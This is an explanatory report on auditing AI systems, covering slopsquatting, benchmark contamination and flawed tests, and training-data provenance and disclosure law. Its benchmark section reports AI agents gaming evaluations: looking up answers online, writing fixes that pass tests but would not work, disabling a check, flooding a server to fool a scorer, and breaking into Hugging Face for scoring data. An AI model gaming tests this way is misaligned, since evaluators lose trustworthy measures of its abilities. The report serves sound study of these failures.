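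Trying to install a package that a model invented is normally just a nuisance, because the installation fails. The danger is that anyone with an email address can register the invented name. An attacker asks popular models for code, notes the packages they invent, and uploads malicious code under one of those names. When a developer later asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine, where it can look for passwords. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, puts the cost of collecting names on a large scale at about $1,160.

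Churilov repeated the experiment with five models in April 2026, using the same questions and nearly 200,000 samples. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named, about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. The one open-weight model was no worse than the others. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker could reach customers of several companies by registering one of them, although the registries block some.

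These rates depend on how the answers are scored. The first versions of Churilov's paper gave rates about a quarter higher, partly because they counted correct code as wrong. For example, Python programmers install "scikit-image" but import it as "skimage", so software that looks up "skimage" may wrongly report it as an invented package. The choice of unit also matters. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package named but the lowest per answer, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions.

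So far attackers seem to have made little use of the package names that models invent. Within six months, 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%) had become real packages, and at least one of these carried malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. But the models still suggest at least 23 names that hosted malware until the registries removed it.

Checking that a package exists before installing it catches harmless inventions but misses the attack, because the attacker has made sure that the package exists. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), which tested coding models that run on a user's own computer, software flagged 179 of 823 package names. About half of the flagged names did not exist, and the rest existed but had suspicious details, though some of these may be innocent lookalikes.

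A bank is better off with a list of approved packages and a build system that installs only those. When an agent requests a new package, a person checks who publishes it, how old it is and whether the project's own website lists it under that name, then pins the exact version. Each check takes some time, but most programs reuse the same few dozen packages.

### Where the bar is higher than for text

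The bank accepted up to one false promise in 1,000 replies because it can apologise and refund a late fee. That limit would be far too lax for abuse imagery, since it would have allowed 4,600 such images among Grok's 4.6 million pictures. The standard is stricter for abuse imagery, and for sexual images of real people, because the harm is done once the picture exists and spreads. A developer therefore has to block the capability and then test the block.

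Public-facing code also needs a stricter standard than a letter, because a misleading letter usually affects one customer, while an attacker who finds one security hole can use it repeatedly against every customer. Draft code that a programmer will read and test is no more dangerous than a draft letter.

For most other failures, image and audio models need different tests from text models, but not stricter standards. The bank's leaflets don't need to be fairer than its letters, or its phone calls more accurate, but the bank has to review pictures in sets and listen to the speech. For cloned voices, the standard depends on who offers the cloning. The bank can settle consent for its own assistant's voice with a contract, while a company that sells cloning to the public has to expect some customers to impersonate other people.

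| Modality | Typical failure | Test | Scorer | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | False promise to a customer | Replies to real past questions | Automated judge, then staff | Very rare failures; new kinds of question |
| Image | Undressing a real person | Requests with volunteers' photographs, on every product | Classifier and human raters | Consent isn't visible in the picture |
| Image | Child abuse imagery | Direct tests by authorised testers; filter tests for others | Authorised testers; filter logs | Most developers can't test the model directly |
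| Image | Bias across a campaign | Many pictures from one neutral request | At least two raters for each picture | Guesswork about age and ethnicity; choice of comparison |
| Audio | Cloning without consent | Attempts to clone a colleague's voice from old audio | Testers record whether the product stops them | A clone from another service can read the consent script |
| Audio | Misheard amount or date | Calls over a real phone line | Listeners write down what they heard | Accents, hearing loss and bad lines that the test left out |
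| Code | Program works but has a security hole | Functional tests, then attacks, in the bank's own project | Automated attacks, plus human review | Attacks that nobody has written yet |
| Code | Invented package | Look up every package name | Registry records and an approved list | A malicious package that really exists |

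## Audits of benchmarks

Before the bank tests an assistant, it has to choose a model, and suppliers advertise their models with benchmark scores. These scores can mislead the bank even when they are calculated correctly.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 500 questions about consumer finance, 100 were on a public website that the developer copied into its model's training data, answers included. The model answers 95 of those correctly and 240 of the other 400 (60%), so the developer reports a score of 67%. A bank that asks the model new questions of the same kind should expect it to get about 60% right.

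The error is the leaked share multiplied by the gap between the two success rates, here 0.2 × 35 = 7 percentage points. The margin of error doesn't reveal it, because it accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for the model having seen some of them. On 500 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 71%, which excludes the 60% that the bank will get. A rival model that scored 65% with no leaked questions would rank below this one, even though its success rate on unseen questions would be 5 points higher.

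### How to find leaked questions

A developer that suspects contamination can search its training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This catches exact copies but misses translated or reworded questions. The bank can't run this search without the training data. Removing only some of the leaked questions only partly corrects the score. If the developer finds and drops half of the 100 leaked questions, the score on the remaining 450 is still about 64%.

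Many benchmark makers include a canary string in their files, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can then filter any page containing the code out of their training data, and testers can check whether a model can complete it. A model that completes the code has almost certainly been trained on a marked file. But people copy test questions into forum posts without the code, so a model may have been trained on many of the questions without the code, even if its developer filtered carefully.

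An order test checks whether a model was trained on a benchmark, and it doesn't require access to the training data. The questions in a published file usually come in an arbitrary order, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign that order no more probability than any other. The tester computes the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in 99 random orders. Without exposure to the file, the chance that the published order ranks first is one in 100. The test is invalid if the questions have a natural order, such as easy to hard, and it will miss a leak if the developer shuffled the questions during training. It also requires the model's word probabilities, which a supplier may not reveal.

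A fresh parallel test is the most useful method for a buyer because it measures the size of the error as well as detecting it. Someone writes new questions of the same kind and compares scores on the old and new questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) cites such a test for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Scores dropped significantly on the new problems, probably because the old ones had leaked.

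The new questions may be harder, though. Models trained before the original test came out can help settle this, since they should do equally well on both sets if the sets are equally hard. Small parallel tests are also unreliable. With 200 new questions, a fall from 67% to 60% is within the range of chance, and with 500 it is only just outside.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark to remove flawed ones. Developers routinely reported scores on it when announcing new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and advised other developers to do the same.

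OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of its two reasons. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns to try to draw out details of the official repair. GPT-5 had been given the repair, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three questioned models could reproduce the repair or the exact task description for some tasks, and Gemini did so from a task's ID alone.

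These probes show that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples without a count. A model may also have learned from a repair that it can't recite, so a failed probe doesn't rule out that the model saw the repair in training.

The other reason was faulty tests. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description hadn't requested. The remaining 5.1% had assorted problems.

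The 59.4% fault rate doesn't carry over to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI deliberately audited the ones that o3 found hard. But the 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark. If those tasks are nearly impossible, a model that has never seen the answers can't score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the project's release notes. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the task description didn't mention it.

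OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

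A broken task can lower a score if its tests are so strict that they reject good repairs, or raise it if they are so lax that they accept incomplete ones. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% of the benchmark must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory. OpenAI isn't a neutral auditor, because it sells coding models that compete on both benchmarks. But its audit of SWE-bench Verified names specific tasks, which anyone can look up.

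### Passing without doing the task

Even a model with clean training data can find the answers during the test. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, found that agents with web search were retrieving test questions with their answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. This can happen with a benchmark released after the model's training ended, so checks on training data would not catch it.

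NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test logs for agents that looked up the answers or satisfied the scoring program without doing the task. An AI tool read the logs, and people confirmed each successful case. Solutions to Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, are online, and CAISI found that GPT-5 used them in three cases and o3 in one. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up the repaired code in two tasks. On the same benchmark, o4-mini wrote five repairs that passed the tests but wouldn't have worked in practice, including one in which it disabled the check that was exposing the fault.

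In CVE-Bench, agents must attack a server through a particular known weakness. In one task, exploiting the weakness should have sent the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o flooded the server with random data instead, and the scoring program detected only that the server had stopped responding.

Five tasks out of 498 is one percentage point, so none of this would have changed CAISI's SWE-bench results much. But failed attempts to cheat were far more common, and CAISI's tool may have missed some successful ones. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic measured the tendency more directly by building versions of common benchmarks that a model can pass only by cheating. According to CAISI's summary, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. This trend is worrying for anyone who relies on old scoring programs. In July 2026, agents under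 test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for scoring information.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) sets two requirements for a benchmark. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and the scorer should record a pass only if the agent completed the task. The paper turns these requirements into a checklist and applies it to existing benchmarks, including τ-bench, which simulates customer service and includes some requests that the agent should refuse. For those tasks the scorer expects an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. A bank that looked only at the pass rate could mistake an agent that does nothing for a mediocre assistant.

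Zhu and colleagues found that such faults can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests agents that try to improve scientific models, and its protocol shows what the checklist involves in practice. The agent under test can't reach the final test data. A second agent computes the score using standard code, not code that the first agent wrote, and a third reads every run for signs of gaming. The project added these barriers after a pilot study exposed shortcuts.

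### The best of ten attempts

Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, a lead that on the site's scale means users prefer the model about 64% of the time. Part of such a gain can be real, since one version may be better than the others. But Singh and colleagues also entered versions on the real site and found that a developer could gain from multiple entries even when the models were identical.

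The leaderboard's operators replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that a developer who submitted fewer than a competitor wasn't treated unfairly. This addresses access, but a reader who sees one score still doesn't know how many others the developer discarded.

Picking the best of several versions also inflates scores on ordinary benchmarks. Suppose a supplier tests ten versions on the 500 finance questions, and each has a true success rate of 60%. If the versions make their mistakes on different questions, the best one will score about 63% by luck. Reporting only that score would be truthful but misleading, and the remedy is to report the other nine as well.

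### Does the test measure what its name says?

A benchmark can have a misleading name even if its questions have not leaked and its answer key is perfect. Psychologists say a test has construct validity when its score is good evidence about what it is said to measure. The largest of these audits, by Bean and colleagues, looked for construct validity in papers that introduced benchmarks for language models.

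*Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. A keyword search cut an initial 46,114 papers to 2,189, screening by a language model reduced these to 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare models.

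These percentages depend on judgment. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but the broad pattern is too strong for coding errors to explain. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and those that need audio or video.

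Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Contestants can't use calculators, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model with a top score may still make arithmetic errors with the untidy figures in a real loan account.

One remedy is to check whether a benchmark's scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability and differ from those from tests of unrelated abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 benchmarks. For image and audio benchmarks, the bank can run a cruder check by removing the image or audio that the benchmark is supposed to test. If a model answers questions about pictures almost as well without them, most of its score comes from the wording or from memory. If it does equally well with a transcript in place of a recording, the benchmark doesn't measure how well it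 copes with accents or a bad phone line.

### NIST's guidance on running and reporting benchmarks

NIST's AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. CAISI published it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST describes the practices as preliminary. An international group of ten members, including the UK, Japan and the EU, was still building on the draft when it issued its own guidance for outside testers in July.

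The draft recommends that evaluators decide what they want to know before they pick a benchmark, then record their settings, look for bugs, estimate uncertainty and qualify their claims. It also suggests publishing results for individual questions, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. With results for individual questions, the bank could do the calculation at the start of this section itself. If it learned that 100 questions had leaked, it could remove them and get 60%.

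*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers read a test's questions themselves where they can. It also recommends comparing automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample, since automated judges make mistakes too. It notes that automating can steer testers towards whatever a machine can score easily. The bank, for example, might check whether a letter contains the right date but never whether a worried customer could follow it.

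Uncertainty intervals also need care. A companion document, NIST's AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Buyers usually want the second, which is harder to know. NIST estimates it with a statistical model that treats the questions as a sample of varying difficulty, and demonstrates the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks.

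Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticises the draft for concentrating too much on average accuracy. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and recommends running every task several times. Two assistants may both succeed 70% of the time, but if one always fails on the same kinds of request, a bank can send those to its staff. If the other fails on different requests each day, the bank can't tell in advance which ones to send. In Princeton's data, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

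The controls below are the ones a buyer can ask a supplier or an outside tester for.

| Control | What it catches | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions, replaced regularly | Leaks into training data; answers posted online | Faulty answers that no outsider can see; new questions may be harder or easier than old ones |
| Logged runs without open internet access | Answers looked up during the test | Answers left by accident in the test's own files |
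| People or AI tools reading the transcripts | Tricks that satisfy the scorer; bugs in the test | Tricks that nobody has told the reader to look for |
| Intervals and repeated runs | Differences between models that are only luck | Leaks and bad answer keys, which shift the whole interval |
| A count of all versions and attempts | The best of many tries presented as the only one | Attempts that the developer doesn't declare |
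| Disclosure of who paid and who saw the questions | Conflicts of interest | Informal access that nobody wrote down |

Transcripts are probably the most important item to press for, because they reveal problems that are not visible in the score. They are long, and CAISI uses AI models to read them. It gives the models a list of known tricks for each benchmark, with examples, and a general category for anything else that looks wrong.

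### Private or public questions?

Keeping test questions private is the obvious way to guard against contamination, and governments are starting to provide such questions. In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which grades models on data their developers can't see beforehand (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme starts with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

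But secrecy does not fix the other faults. CAISI's copy of CVE-Bench included private tasks, and models still found ways around its scoring program. Secrecy can even keep a faulty answer key in use for longer. Outsiders can find errors in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks and tests are public, but users of a private benchmark have to rely on its owner to check for them.

A benchmark's owner may also have reasons to favour a particular developer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines private evaluators such as Scale AI, which sells training data to some of the developers whose models it ranks. Funding can raise the same concern. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mostly private set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to much of it. Epoch made the funding public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. This does not prove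 that OpenAI trained on the problems, but readers of the score needed to know about the funding and access.

Owners can get much of the benefit of both public and private benchmarks by keeping the current questions private, showing them to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and publishing each set once they have replaced it. Outsiders can then check the old answer keys and judge how careful the owners have been. This costs more than a public file because somebody has to keep writing new questions of matching difficulty. The cost is reasonable when a score will decide a large purchase or a safety claim, but a public benchmark with a fresh parallel test is enough for a rough shortlist of models.

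The bank already has a private benchmark in its 3,000 replies to customers' questions about missed payments. If it runs the benchmark through the supplier's online service, the questions pass through the supplier's computers. The contract should therefore bar the supplier from training on them, and the bank should still test the next model with new questions.

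## Audits of training data: sources, permission and disclosure

The bank knows where its 3,000 test letters came from, but it knows much less about the text, pictures and code its supplier used to train the model. Most of what it can find out is second-hand.

People often merge three separate questions about training data: where the material came from, whether the developer had permission to use it, and whether an outsider can check. A developer can do well on one and badly on another. It may have exact records showing that a book came from a pirate site, or have paid for a photo archive under a contract that forbids naming the seller. It may also publish its whole dataset after ignoring objections from thousands of owners.

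### How a photograph and a code file lose their labels

Suppose a hiker posts a photograph of a friend on her blog. A notice on the page allows non-commercial reuse with credit. The site's robots.txt file lists the pages that crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) should not visit. The friend was asked only about appearing on the blog, and he agreed.

A crawler saves the blog page, including its licence line, unless robots.txt forbids it. A dataset builder then goes through billions of saved pages and keeps only each picture's link and caption, so the licence line is lost because it was elsewhere on the page. Filters remove pictures that are too small, look pornographic or don't match their captions, but they don't usually check for a licence. The developer then downloads the picture from the link and shrinks it, which often strips out the photographer's name stored in the file,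 and the model trained on it contains no link back to the blog.

Opt-outs also come too late for many copies. If the hiker blocks crawlers in 2025, the copy saved in 2022 stays in circulation. Robots.txt applies to a site, so it doesn't protect a copy that someone has reposted on an open forum. Nobody recorded the friend's consent, so there was no record to pass along.

Permission is somewhat easier to trace for code. A programmer might publish a function under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as copies keep the copyright notice. The licence is normally a separate file at the top of the project, and careful dataset builders record it with every file they collect. But builders also delete duplicates, and the copy they keep may come from another project that reused the function under a different licence. Some filters also remove the comments at the top of a file, where the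 notice often appears. If the model later reproduces the function, it will probably leave out the notice.

A builder could avoid these losses by storing the licence text and the date of the robots.txt check beside each link. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, went further for its Apertus models by removing pages from old crawls if the site owners had since blocked AI crawlers.

### What auditors found in public datasets

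The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them, and more than half of the licences they did show were wrong. Many of the errors made a dataset look freer to use than its creators intended.

The Data Provenance Initiative's 2024 audit covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets released since 1990. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. This can happen when someone collects video clips from a site that forbids commercial reuse and releases the collection under an open licence. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell a customer that it used only openly licensed datasets and still have trained on restricted material.

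The Initiative also found that website owners were withdrawing permission quickly. In the year to spring 2024, new robots.txt rules fully closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources.

These audits stop in 2024, and they cover datasets that anyone can download. The private collections of large developers may be better or worse.

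The best-known audit of image training data concerns LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links and captions that a German nonprofit published in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that it suspected of linking to child abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Because the researchers couldn't lawfully view the images, they matched digital fingerprints against databases of known abuse material and sent other suspicious links to child-protection groups that are allowed to check them. The true number was probably higher, because many links had died and the databases cover only images that someone has already reported.

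Random sampling would almost certainly have missed the suspected entries. They make up about one in 1.8 million, so a sample of 4,000, as in China's reference method, would have had roughly one chance in 450 of including even one. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a version with 2,236 links removed, but this didn't change models already trained on the old version.

Later audits found more ordinary breaches of privacy. Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B and found 170 photographs of Brazilian children, some from family blogs. In 2025, university researchers examined 0.1% of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image links, and found passports, credit cards, birth certificates and more than 800 job applications. People had put all of this online, but few could have meant it to be used for training a model.

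### The EU's public summary

Outsiders can't search most private datasets, so the EU requires developers of general-purpose models to describe theirs. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a three-part form.

The opening part identifies the developer and model, and gives the amount of training data of each kind in very broad ranges. The middle range for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a factor of 10,000. The form then asks about sources:

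| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
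| Users' data | Whether the developer trained on it, and which products it came from |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models produced it |

The last part covers how the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The hiker would learn little from this form because her blog is far too small to be in the top 10% of domains, and small companies may list even fewer (5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower). The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell the owner of an unlisted site, on request, whether they scraped it. The Commission also won't check whether a developer used any particular work.

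### Grading the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives a contact address. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1, and important checks carry more weight. The scores are used to calculate a transparency grade, based on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, based on whether readers can find and understand it.

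In January 2026 they found only four summaries, plus a Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model that resembled one. The Apertus summary scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. In response to the template's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Five days after the EU could start issuing fines on 2 August, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported an average transparency grade of about C for the summaries. It found that no developer had listed the domains it crawled, although the template asks for them. Many cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so site owners couldn't look up which pages were in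 it. The summary for xAI's Grok didn't mention removing child abuse images.

By early December the count had reached 80 summaries, of which the Lab had graded 64. These are some of the grades in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
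| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney | Image and video models | D | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Small open developers received nearly all the top grades. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta got better than D+ for usefulness. Simpler data explains part of the gap. Bria AI, which makes image models, trains only on licensed pictures, and the template requires very little information about those. A company that scrapes millions of sites has many more fields to fill in, and so more chances to make mistakes.

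The grades also depend on judgment. The researchers chose the weights and treated optional fields as compulsory. One person scored each of the first five documents and another checked the scores, which is weaker than two people scoring separately. More importantly, AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* assumes that a statement is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it, so a developer could get an A with false statements that were consistent with each other.

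The Lab also listed 46 models, 14 of them Google's, that it thinks should have a summary but for which it found none. This count is less certain than the grades, because the rules let one summary cover several models if their summaries would be identical, and the summary for a model built on an earlier one need only describe the added data. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna has a summary but GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't, and outsiders don't know how the two are related.

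Enforcement may have encouraged some developers to publish. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. But new models keep appearing, and 12 of the 16 summaries still awaiting a grade in December were Microsoft's, many for old models. The doubling since August is therefore weaker evidence of an industry-wide change than it looks.

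### California's law and the limits of disclosure

California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including the sources, whether any of the data is under copyright, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information. Unlike the EU, California has no standard form for this summary. The programmer Willison quotes the training-data page for Inkling, where Thinking Machines Lab discloses that the model's data includes public-domain content and content that "may be subject to intellectual property protection", a description that could apply to almost any large model.

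Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that data transparency laws fail in three ways. One is that they often require developers to disclose the wrong information. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs to be able to submit its title and get a yes or no, which no current law requires. A general statement that the training data includes books doesn't answer her question.

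Enforcement is also weak, especially in California. AB 2013 doesn't make any agency responsible for enforcing it. The state's attorney general can probably sue under California's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Private individuals who sue in California would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is harder than showing that someone copied their work. A developer may reasonably decide that breaking AB 2013 is cheaper than giving evidence to people who might sue for copyright infringement.

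Their third point is that disclosure may not change what developers do, even when it is accurate. Shen and colleagues compare training-data summaries with American food labels. Regulators who sampled products at random in 1994 found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, and they later stopped checking this way. Laboratories can at least test food, but nobody can tell by questioning a model whether the people in its training photographs gave consent.

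Summaries still have some use. The EU's template shows when a developer has left out its list of domains, and a regulator can then demand the list. But the bank shouldn't treat a summary as proof that the developer had permission to use the data.

### The developers' case for confidentiality

Developers have reasons to keep some details of their training data private. Choosing sources, cleaning them and deciding how much of each to use takes expensive experiments, and a rival could copy the results from a detailed disclosure. Contracts with publishers may forbid either side from revealing the terms. A full list of sites would also help anyone who wanted to plant harmful text on sites that a developer was likely to collect from again.

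The European Commission accepted much of this argument. Its template covers only the most basic facts about licensed data and leaves out the proportion of a developer's data that came from each source.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, replies that completed summaries would reveal no real secrets, because all the large developers start from much the same material, which is everything they can get from the public web. That is plausible, but hard to confirm while nobody publishes a list of domains. The argument is also stronger for the names of sites than for how developers mix and clean the data, where they have more to lose. A developer could answer one site owner's question about one domain without revealing anything else, so confidentiality is a poor reason to refuse the requests that the Commission recommends answering.

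### What the law permits

In the EU, a company may copy material for text and data mining if it can lawfully access the material and the owner has not opted out by reserving that right. The opt-out signal is therefore legally important, but it is one of the first pieces of information lost as data moves from the web page to the model.

US law relies on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use transforms the work and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies. Judge Alsup held that training on books and scanning books it had bought were fair use by Anthropic, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their market,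 but he added that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal.

Anthropic then settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. According to a newspaper report that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it had not trained its commercially released models on the copies covered by the settlement. The payment was therefore compensation for how the company got the books. It isn't a going rate for permission to train, and it doesn't give Anthropic a licence for the future.

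The first US appeals court to decide a dispute over AI training ruled against the AI company. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine using material from a rival, Thomson Reuters. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Judge Bibas (2025) rejected ROSS's fair-use defence, reversing part of his earlier decision. The Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026, as Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the search engine didn't generate new content, so the ruling doesn't settle the cases about generative models.

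The court also held that copyright protects the headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law in court opinions. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't cover wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

The bank can learn most from how ROSS got its data. Sullivan and Seibel (2025) explain that ROSS had licensed a set of legal memos from another company, which had written them using Thomson Reuters' headnotes. ROSS lost the case despite this contract because the seller couldn't grant rights that belonged to Thomson Reuters.

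Some rightsholders have begun to sell permission directly. In October 2025 Universal Music Group settled its lawsuit against Udio, which generates songs, and licensed its recordings and compositions for a new service planned for 2026. The two companies said the service would train on authorised music and that users' creations would stay inside it. Such deals suit music because a few companies control much of the catalogue, but it would be impossible to sign one with every blogger.

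### Training only on open material

Another approach is to use only material that anyone may reuse. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) is an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, including old books, government documents, scientific papers and code. A work is openly licensed if the copyright holder allows anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. The hiker's photograph would not count as openly licensed because she ruled out commercial use.

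The researchers trained two models on it, each with seven billion parameters. These performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. A developer can therefore build a capable model from open text, but this result doesn't show that open text would be enough for a leading one. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models of similar size trained on far more text did better.

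Open licences also leave some problems unsolved. People post others' work under licences they had no right to grant, so the collection's builders had to leave out sources they didn't trust. Many licences require credit, which model outputs rarely include. And a licence from the copyright holder doesn't resolve privacy concerns for people mentioned in the text.

The bank could reasonably use such a model to sort incoming letters. For its telephone assistant, a more capable model with weaker documentation may be the safer choice, because a wrong repayment figure is more likely than a copyright claim.

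### What the bank can ask for

The bank can't inspect the training data, but it can ask for documents and contract terms before it buys.

| What the bank asks for | How it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The EU summary for the exact model version | Shows the kinds of source and any missing fields | Whether the statements are true |
| A warranty that the developer obtained its data lawfully and respected opt-outs | Gives the bank a claim if this is false | Developers may refuse, or promise only what they know |
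| An indemnity against copyright claims | The developer pays legal costs and damages | Caps and exclusions |
| Notice of lawsuits, court orders and changes to the data | Gives the bank time to switch models | Settlements with secret terms |

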